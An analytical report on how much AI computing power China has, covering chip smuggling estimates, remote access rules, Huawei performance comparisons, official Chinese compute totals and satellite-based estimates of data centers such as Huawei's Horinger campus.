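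US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. If he is right, the share of smuggling that is detected depends partly on how hard officials look, and detection rates borrowed from tax evasion are a poor guide to it. New cases also keep appearing. In early October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. If those servers were similar to Super Micro's, they would add about 17,000 H100e to the alleged total.

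### Estimating smuggling from sellers in China

Epoch's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It adapts a method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper. The evidence comes mainly from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and had contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them.

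Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers of smuggled chips in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025, when journalists reported less about how many there were. Sales per seller are even less certain. Some sellers had dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000, so Epoch assumed that each sold about 200 to 12,000 a year. It raised the upper end of that range for the months in 2025 when the US government had banned sales of the H20, because the Financial Times had found one company that moved almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

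The middle of these ranges for 2024 is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which brings the total to 146,000. For both years together, its simulation gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The high end combines many sellers with large sales per seller. Several sellers may advertise the same shipment, which would inflate any estimate made this way.

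### How Epoch combined the two estimates

Epoch's combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is higher than a weighted average of the two separate medians, 530,000 and 700,000, which would be below 615,000 because Epoch gave more weight to the lower estimate, the one for diversion. The combined median is higher because Epoch averaged individual random draws from the two simulations, not their medians, and a few very high draws raise the result.

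Suppose each of two methods could give 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million, all equally likely. The median of each is 500,000. Drawing once from each method gives nine equally likely pairs, whose averages in thousands are 200, 350, 350, 500, 1,100, 1,100, 1,250, 1,250 and 2,000. The median of these averages is 1.1 million, because five of the nine pairs include a draw of 2 million. The likely range also narrows. An average of 200,000 requires a low draw from both methods, which has a probability of one in nine, compared with one in three for a single method.

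This narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, and here they are partly linked. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the evidence on resale. The Financial Times reported over $1 billion in smuggled chips in mid-2025, and some of these may have been in Super Micro servers. An analyst who did not know which method to trust could instead pick one at random for each draw. With equal weights, this gives a range of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million, which probably describes the uncertainty better.

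### Earlier estimates of smuggling

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

The estimates are closer when counted in chips than in H100e, because they are based on different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 but counted every chip as a full H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s. Correcting this would lower ChinaTalk's smuggling total from 452,000 H100e to about 415,000.

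These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and ran a similar simulation, Epoch used the CNAS method for its resale estimate, and all three relied on many of the same newspaper investigations.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), data from the research company SemiAnalysis indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If one H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for about 1.1 million H100s. The number of H100e would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells, which do more arithmetic per watt. The 1.1 million estimate is well above Epoch's median, but SemiAnalysis published its figure in late 2026, and it may include chips that arrived after the period Epoch's estimate covers.

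### Mirror trade data

Economists call two countries' records of the same trade *mirror data*, and a large mismatch may be a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain why China's figure is higher, because a smuggler has a strong reason to hide a server's destination when it leaves Malaysia but less reason to hide its origin when it reaches China, which does not enforce American export controls.

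The gap of $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Super Micro case. But smuggled chips often sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if the Chinese records include that markup, the estimate falls to 90,000 to 120,000. Either estimate is plausible for one smuggling route if the total is 660,000.

The difference could also have innocent explanations. Because China records where a product was made, it may list servers from a Malaysian factory as imports from Malaysia even if the factory sold them to a distributor in Singapore or Hong Kong. CFR describes a similar effect in US-China trade, where shipments through Hong Kong traditionally made American import figures higher than China's export figures. The two customs services may also classify the same machine differently, for example as a server in one country and computer parts in the other. Import values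 usually include freight and insurance, but these add only a few percent and could not explain a sixfold difference.

Large gaps between two countries' trade figures are common in other trade too. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) describes a record gap between the exports to the United States that China reported for 2025 and the imports that American customs counted, with tariff fraud among the possible causes.

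An analyst can test the rerouting explanation by checking Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong. If these exports are worth around $3 billion more than buyers there could plausibly use, the excess servers probably went on to China. The trade could still be illegal, since US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China.

Imports into Malaysia are less informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia grew from $3.4 million in March 2023 to almost $1.9 billion two years later. But companies have built many real data centers in Malaysia, so imports would have surged with or without smuggling. Nvidia's accounts can't establish whether chips were smuggled either. TrendForce notes that the company reports revenue by where it sends the bill rather than where it ships the chips.

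Records of individual shipments are better evidence but cover much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, around half a percent of the alleged value of the Super Micro scheme.

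### Dies made abroad for Huawei

Estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips leave out another illicit source of computing power, processor dies made abroad for blacklisted Chinese companies. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, yet its Ascend 910C contains dies from TSMC in Taiwan. A company in Huawei's position can get dies through an intermediary that claims to have designed the chip and orders it in its own name. The dies then go to China, where Huawei builds them into finished chips.

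ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired about 650,000 Huawei 910C chips, which contain 1.3 million dies and provide roughly as much compute as 500,000 H100s. That is slightly more than its estimate for all smuggled chips. If most of these dies came from TSMC, China would have obtained about twice as much compute by evading export controls as the smuggling estimate alone suggests. Adding the dies to the national total would count them twice, because they are already included as Huawei chips.

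US rules try to stop this at the factory. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip is subject to the AI controls unless it can show otherwise or the designer has US approval. A November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The change should make such orders harder to place, but it doesn't help estimate how many dies Huawei already has.

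### Why nobody counts rented chips

*Remote access* means using chips in another country through a cloud provider. It was generally legal until November 2026, provided the customer was not under sanctions and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. The export controls applied to the movement of chips, so they generally did not stop a company in Beijing from running its work on chips in Malaysia.

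No public body measures remote access. Customs records can show that a server entered Malaysia, and Nvidia knows which company bought it, but usually only the cloud provider knows who is using it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas.

ChinaTalk built its estimate of about one million H100e from individual projects. The largest source of uncertainty is a data center complex in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk added projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and used tender documents and other reports to estimate what Chinese companies rent elsewhere. It then scaled up the total to allow for arrangements it had not found. It also asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves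 Chinese companies, but none gave a figure.

Small differences in that share would change the total considerably. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. On a world total of 20 million H100e, that is about 14 million. Each 1% of this that Chinese companies rent would be about 140,000 H100e. An estimate will also be many times higher if it includes every chip Chinese companies could legally rent than if it includes only data centers built for them.

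Delayed and canceled contracts provide a rough check on ChinaTalk's figure. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the US restricted remote access in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that would pay for about 720,000 chips for one year or 240,000 for three. The contracts may include chips that were not yet running and customers outside China, so the comparison shows only that demand on the scale ChinaTalk describes is plausible.

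In training, chips mainly need fast connections to one another, and a developer can deliver the data once. ChinaTalk's argument that the delay in sending data over long distances makes rented chips unsuitable for Chinese companies' large training runs is therefore unconvincing. Fortune (2025) cites a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and bring them back to China. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

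### What reporting rules would reveal

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ended general permission for remote access when it took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. According to AIAIAI.FYI, data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access.

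License applications, customer checks and shipment reports should give the US government much better records of who uses American chips abroad, but outside analysts may not see those records. The rule could make public estimates worse, because Chinese companies that used to rent chips openly now have a reason to use front companies. ByteDance could still rent chips for recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, because these need no license. An outsider could not easily tell whether it was also training language models on the same chips.

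Estimates made around the end of 2026 are particularly hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a report, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were considering reserving capacity before restrictions arrived. New contracts from that period may therefore reflect fear of the restrictions more than a need for computing power.

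ChinaTalk has called for a general "know your customer" rule that would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. The Biden administration proposed one in January 2024 but did not put it into effect. Two rules now cover parts of the idea. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers of licensed chips to screen their own cloud customers, and the November rule adds checks at overseas data centers. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act was still pending in mid-November.

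Some object to these checks on privacy grounds, because they would give the government information about many customers who have nothing to do with China. Cloud providers also fear liability if a customer deceives them, and the Super Micro case suggests that some customers would try. The November rule has also been criticized because of who wrote it. BIS (2026) acknowledges that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

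Another proposal is to have chips verify their own location. A chip could hold a secret key and use it to answer messages from servers at known places. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must come from less than 1,000 kilometers away. Inspectors would no longer rely on serial numbers, which someone can attach to an empty server. But the method works only for chips with the necessary software and a network connection, and a smuggler could keep a chip offline. Chip buyers may also worry that a tracking function would give hackers or a foreign government a way in. Even a reliable system would show only where a chip is, so an analyst would still need the cloud provider's records to find out whether a company in China was using it.

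## How much of the computing power can be used

A country can own a million AI chips and still be unable to train a frontier model, because training requires tens of thousands of chips to update the model's weights in step. One slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others. Serving users requires less coordination between chips, because most requests are independent and a company can handle them in different buildings or cities.

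### Fake, pseudo and true clusters

In 2023 and 2024 many Chinese companies and local governments bought AI chips without the networks or staff for large training runs. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, a summary of two Chinese press investigations, reports a classification by An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud. An described three kinds of "10,000-GPU cluster" (a GPU is the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI):

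- In a *fake* cluster, a company owns 10,000 chips but keeps them in several data centers, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each.
- In a *pseudo* cluster, all 10,000 chips are in one data center, but the owner divides them among separate models.
- In a *true* cluster, all 10,000 are in one data center and can train a single model together.

A national chip count includes all three equally. The distinction between pseudo and true clusters is not sharp, though, because an owner may divide a fully capable cluster among small jobs and later combine the chips for a large one.

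Distance may also matter less than An's classification implies. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, reports that the telecom operator China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometers at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. China Mobile, another operator, reached 98% across several centers with a model of 70 billion parameters (weights). Both were demonstrations by companies with excellent networks, and 70 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards. These results don't help the owner of a few hundred chips in a county data center with an ordinary connection.

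### Idle chips

The Chinese news site TMTPost estimated that the country's AI computing centers supplied 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million of them. ChinaTalk puts the utilization rate at 32%. Half a year has about 4,370 hours, so 1.7 billion chip-hours equals about 390,000 chips available around the clock. The magazine Caijing estimated that China added a million AI chips in 2024 alone, so TMTPost's figure probably covers only part of the country's AI chips.

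Speculators and local governments had put some of the idle chips in places with little demand. Demand had also dipped because many companies had given up on training their own models and the public was not yet using the finished ones much. Technical experts expected the dip to last until about mid-2025, so the 32% figure is a poor guide to late 2026.

The evidence for 2025 is mostly descriptive. CAICT says that use varies widely and that centers led by local governments and state-owned investors have the most room to improve. It also mentions a center in Ningbo with utilization above 80% and one in Lichuan that was more than 80% full within three months of opening. CAICT presents these as success stories, so they are unlikely to be typical.

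China's government has been trying to reduce the waste for years. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use. Planners later stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, with possible exceptions for those that used Huawei chips in one of eight national hubs. Some local governments now include operating requirements in their contracts. Dezhou, for example, required a contractor to run its center for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from it. Moving computing power to the hubs will take time, since official figures imply they had less than a quarter of China's AI computing power in early 2025.

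Even a chip that is in use does far less arithmetic than its theoretical maximum. *Model FLOPs utilization* (MFU) is the arithmetic a chip does for the model, as a share of that maximum. CAICT considers 40 to 50% good for a training cluster. If customers used 32% of chip-hours at an MFU of 45%, the centers would deliver about 14% of their theoretical output. But American clusters also fall well short of their maximum, so only the difference in MFU affects a comparison between the two countries.

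A country with low utilization also has a reserve, because in an emergency its government could start using idle chips faster than it could buy or make new ones. Multiplying China's total by 32% would leave out this reserve, although the idle chips are probably the hardest to use for training.

### What the official totals mean

China's government publishes its own total of AI computing power in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports a vice minister's figure of 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) gives 1,590 for 2025, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives 1,882 for the end of March 2026.

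These totals mean little without the *precision*, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. With fewer bits, the numbers are coarser and the chip can process more of them per second. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits halves. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. To convert the official total, divide it by the H100's speed at the same precision:

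| Assumed precision | H100 speed, trillion operations per second | 1,882 EFLOPS in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 495 | 3.8 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.9 million |
| 8-bit | 1,978 | 950,000 |

CAICT states that the 788 EFLOPS figure is for 16-bit operations, which makes it equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. If the ministry still measures at 16 bits, its March 2026 figure is equivalent to 1.9 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million, which excludes rented chips. If the ministry now measures at 8 bits, its figure is only about half of ChinaTalk's estimate.

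The jump from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS in six months is suspicious. If both figures are 16-bit, the increase equals about 810,000 H100s. For the whole of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates imply at most about 610,000 H100e from Huawei and 480,000 from smuggling, and sales of the H20 had stopped in April. Chinese companies may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, or the ministry may have started counting more facilities. It could also have moved from 16-bit to 8-bit figures, which would double the total without any new chips. 1,590 EFLOPS at 8 bits equals almost the same number of H100s as 788 at 16 bits. There is no direct evidence of such a change, but until the ministry explains its method, analysts shouldn't treat the increase as growth in the number of chips.

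A private count doesn't resolve this. The journalist Gu reports that the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing power at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, in line with the official figure for mid-2025. They forecast 1,037 for 2025, but the ministry's figure is 1,590, which is 53% higher.

Official targets were even further off. The 2023 plan set a 2025 target of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. Halfway through 2025, the ministry reported 7.5 times that much AI computing power. A change of precision can't explain most of this gap, because a target of 105 EFLOPS at 32 bits would be only about 210 at 16 bits.

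China's government probably has much better data than it publishes. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization asked companies how many chips they had and what share were Chinese in *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), a notice for a national survey. The survey relied on companies' own reports and covered data centers that were finished, under construction or only planned. A total could be too high if officials included unfinished centers, as CAICT did in its figure for Shenzhen, or too low if companies left out smuggled chips.

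Comparisons with supercomputer rankings are misleading for a similar reason. The Top500 list ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need and AI does not. Particle.news' *China Claims 1,882 Exaflops of AI Compute, Far Above Public Tallies* cites expert estimates that the Chinese total would be 120 to 230 exaflops on a Top500-style measure.

### Why Huawei and Nvidia chips have no single exchange rate

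Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many of them. ChinaTalk responds by comparing two imaginary countries that each have as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few well-connected data centers. "Huaweiopolis" has 7 million, nearly all of them weaker, so it has to move far more data between chips. This is much slower than moving data within a chip. Eight Nvidia B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second with one another. ChinaTalk concludes that Huaweiopolis could not train the next generation of frontier models, however many chips it added.

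How much weaker a Huawei chip is depends on the work. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, compare Huawei's Ascend chips with Nvidia's GB300. Their ratios can be applied to the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026:

| Measure | Huawei chips per GB300 | 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | 2 | 160,000 |
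| Inference | 3 to 5 | 64,000 to 107,000 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 | 32,000 to 40,000 |

The same chips therefore count for four or five times as much by the first measure as by the last. The GB300's raw arithmetic speed is about 5 times the 950DT's. A training gap of 8 or 10 to 1 implies that Nvidia's systems also use 1.6 to 2 times as large a share of their theoretical speed. This is the least certain of the three ratios, because it comes from a model that relies partly on Huawei's own report of 30% MFU on about 6,000 chips.

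Other evidence also suggests that specifications overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. The Ascend 910C's specified 16-bit speed is 76% of the H100's, but Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which it reached about 60% of the H100's performance. They also describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and poorly documented. More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they examined from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. However, Huawei could not supply chips in large numbers for much of that period, so this figure is weak evidence of what its hardware can do now.

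The performance ratio between American and Chinese chips will change with each generation. In late 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations estimated from chipmakers' published plans that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. It expected the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027.

### DeepSeek's chips

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with its parent, a hedge fund. People often repeated this as 50,000 H100s, but the figure also included H800s and the much slower H20s. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s, the total was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model mentioned only 2,048 H800s because it described the cluster used for one training run.

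In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions, and a transcript leaked. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Measured by peak performance, 16,000 Huawei chips equal about 8,000 H100s if they are from the 950 series and 12,000 if they are 910Cs. Four thousand B200s equal about 10,000 H100s, which is within that range, so Liang's comparison is reasonable.

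Liang's figure is compatible with SemiAnalysis's because SemiAnalysis counted Nvidia chips in early 2025, while Liang was talking about Huawei chips a year and a half later. "Allocated" may include chips that Huawei had not yet delivered. If DeepSeek still had all its Nvidia chips, the two figures add up to between 32,000 and 37,000 H100e, excluding rented chips and any other purchases since early 2025.

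Liang probably didn't intend the numbers as a message to foreign governments. He was speaking in private, and Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused a planned fundraising round after the leak. But he had an audience to impress, and a Chinese founder has good reason to talk about Huawei chips, which the government favors, and to say less about restricted American ones.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also checked whether 16,000 Huawei chips would be enough to serve DeepSeek's customers. AI companies measure this work in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's large V4 Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to the smaller V4 Flash. DeepSeek's estimated revenue implies demand of 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chat service. The Huawei chips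 could therefore plausibly meet most of the demand.

They could also do much of the *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer improves a model already trained on a large body of text. A common method is to have the model produce many answers and reward the good ones. Most of this work resembles inference, and separate groups of chips can do it. The first and most expensive stage, *pre-training*, needs a true cluster. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but that doesn't establish their use in pre-training.

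### Meituan's 50,000 chips

The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it took far less arithmetic than if it used all of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the training took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meituan did not name the chip, but it disclosed that each one had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 series and points to the older 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or something similar. Blablová and Rahman list the 910B at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At an MFU of 30%, the calculation would take:

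10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 376 × 10¹² × 0.30) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or about 20.5 days

Chips also lose time to failures, restarts and saving their progress. If they did useful work 75% of the time, the run would take about 27 days, and at 40% it would take about 51. Meituan's claim is therefore feasible. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, so the supply of chips is no obstacle either.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because even with an MFU of 10% and 40% productive time, the run would take only about five months. The arithmetic would look the same if Meituan had secretly done part of the training on Nvidia chips. The engineering details are better evidence. Meituan says memory was its main bottleneck and describes several methods it used to spread the model across chips to deal with this. A company that had trained on Nvidia chips would have had less reason to develop these methods.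 A stricter check would require the length of the run, its MFU and its failure rate, none of which Meituan has published.

If the claim is true, ChinaTalk's argument about Huaweiopolis is too strong, because weaker chips can complete a very large training run when engineers design the model around them. But LongCat performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a larger run, on the scale of Kimi K3's, would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could theoretically finish in about five days. The final run may also account for a fifth or less of a model's total development compute, since developers have to test many ideas first, and a lab with slower chips can test fewer.

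### How computing power is divided among developers

National totals can hide large differences in how much computing power each developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented the chips.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
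|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips Chinese companies could use, including rented ones. The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than most because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between the AI labs and other businesses. DeepSeek's known and estimated chips come to about 2% of OpenAI's total.

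In December 2026 the Institute for Progress projected a gap in computing power of about 10 to 1 between the top five American and top five Chinese developers, and about 8 to 1 between the two countries. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November essay from the Hoover Institution, puts the national ratio at roughly 7 to 1. Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China imply the same ratio.

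The gap between the top developers is wider than the gap between the two countries because China's computing power is less concentrated. By the Institute's figures, the top five Chinese developers' share of their country's total is four-fifths as large as the top five American developers' share of theirs. If the American five had had 10 times as much computing power as the Chinese five at the end of 2025, the Chinese five would have had about 610,000 H100e together, roughly as much as SpaceXAI alone.

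China's government could narrow this gap by directing chips to a single project. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e, which excludes rented chips, is about as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But the chips come from several companies and use different software, networks and number formats. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone in China had trained a single model across several makers' chips. A pooled project would more likely reserve its largest clusters of a single chip type for the main training run and use the other chips for experiments and serving users.

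## Data centers seen from satellites

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a building full of AI chips needs rows of fans or cooling towers to remove that heat. Most of this equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts use such images to estimate how much computing power a site has and when it started running, even if the owner publishes nothing.

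### From an image to an estimate

Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the most detailed public account of how to identify AI data centers from satellite images. The group usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or an existing database. It then searches the area in free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which show cleared land and large roofs, and buys sharper commercial images to identify the equipment. Cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

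The next step is to count and measure the cooling units. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the images showed seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. Applying standard conversions to the towers' water capacity, as stated in a permit, gives about 212 MW.

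Two divisions then lead from heat to chips:

IT power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

*IT power* is the electricity the computers can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The site's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the H100e of each chip.

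The chip type is the weakest part of the calculation, because satellite images don't show what is inside a building. Unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch assumes that the building contains whatever chips the owner was buying a few months before it opened. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can also make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch once applied its formula for evaporative cooling towers to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

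Analysts can use documents to catch such errors. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit often lists how many there are and how powerful each one is. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources whose power figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. It settled on 147 MW.

Fewer documents are usually available for Chinese sites, but local governments do publish notices, tenders and investment approvals. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes approvals in Xinjiang and Qinghai that Bloomberg had found. These approvals are valuable because they name the chips, but they show only what developers intended to buy, and these developers would have needed smugglers to get the chips. Satellite images can at least show whether the buildings were built.

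### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The best-documented Chinese case is a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded the North zone, which a count of roofs would have included, because it had far fewer cooling towers. AI servers can use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space and so need more cooling, which suggests that the North zone probably contains ordinary computers.

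The dated images below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and the last two columns give its estimate of what was running at the time.

| Date | What the images show | IT power, MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | 0 | 0 |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete, Building 4 nearly so, Buildings 2 and 5 under construction | 0 | 0 |
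| June 11, 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| March 5, 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1, a crane over Building 4 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 170 | 81,000 |

A still satellite image can show that a fan is turning. The satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. Vapor is stronger evidence than a moving fan that a data center is operating, because it means the cooling tower is removing heat. Parked cars are weaker evidence, because they may belong to builders and electricians.

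Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power. To allow for unused racks, Epoch multiplied this capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, which gives about 217 MW. One of the four, Building 2, was not yet running in August. Subtracting its share, about 46 MW, leaves about 170 MW.

Cottier and Bye worked out which chips were inside from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after sale. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, which works out to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around it. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

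The authors consider this plausible because it would take only about 11% of the 910Cs sold. This is a fairly weak check, since three times as many chips would also have been available.

The 76% is more questionable. It is a figure for a whole district, and Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller or emptier than their neighbors. The estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e if they were full and fall to 53,000 if they were half full. Building 5 accounts for nearly half of the total, but the evidence that it is running is a finished exterior and moving fans in one image.

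According to a local government notice, the remaining building, Building 2, completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch allowed three months to install the servers, so it expects the building to start running in late December, which would bring the campus to 216 MW and 104,000 H100e.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, had 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100e in June 2026. Horinger has 18% as much power but only 7% as much compute, because its Huawei chips need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, including the equipment around them, while the Nvidia B200 and B300 chips at Colossus 2 need about 0.85.

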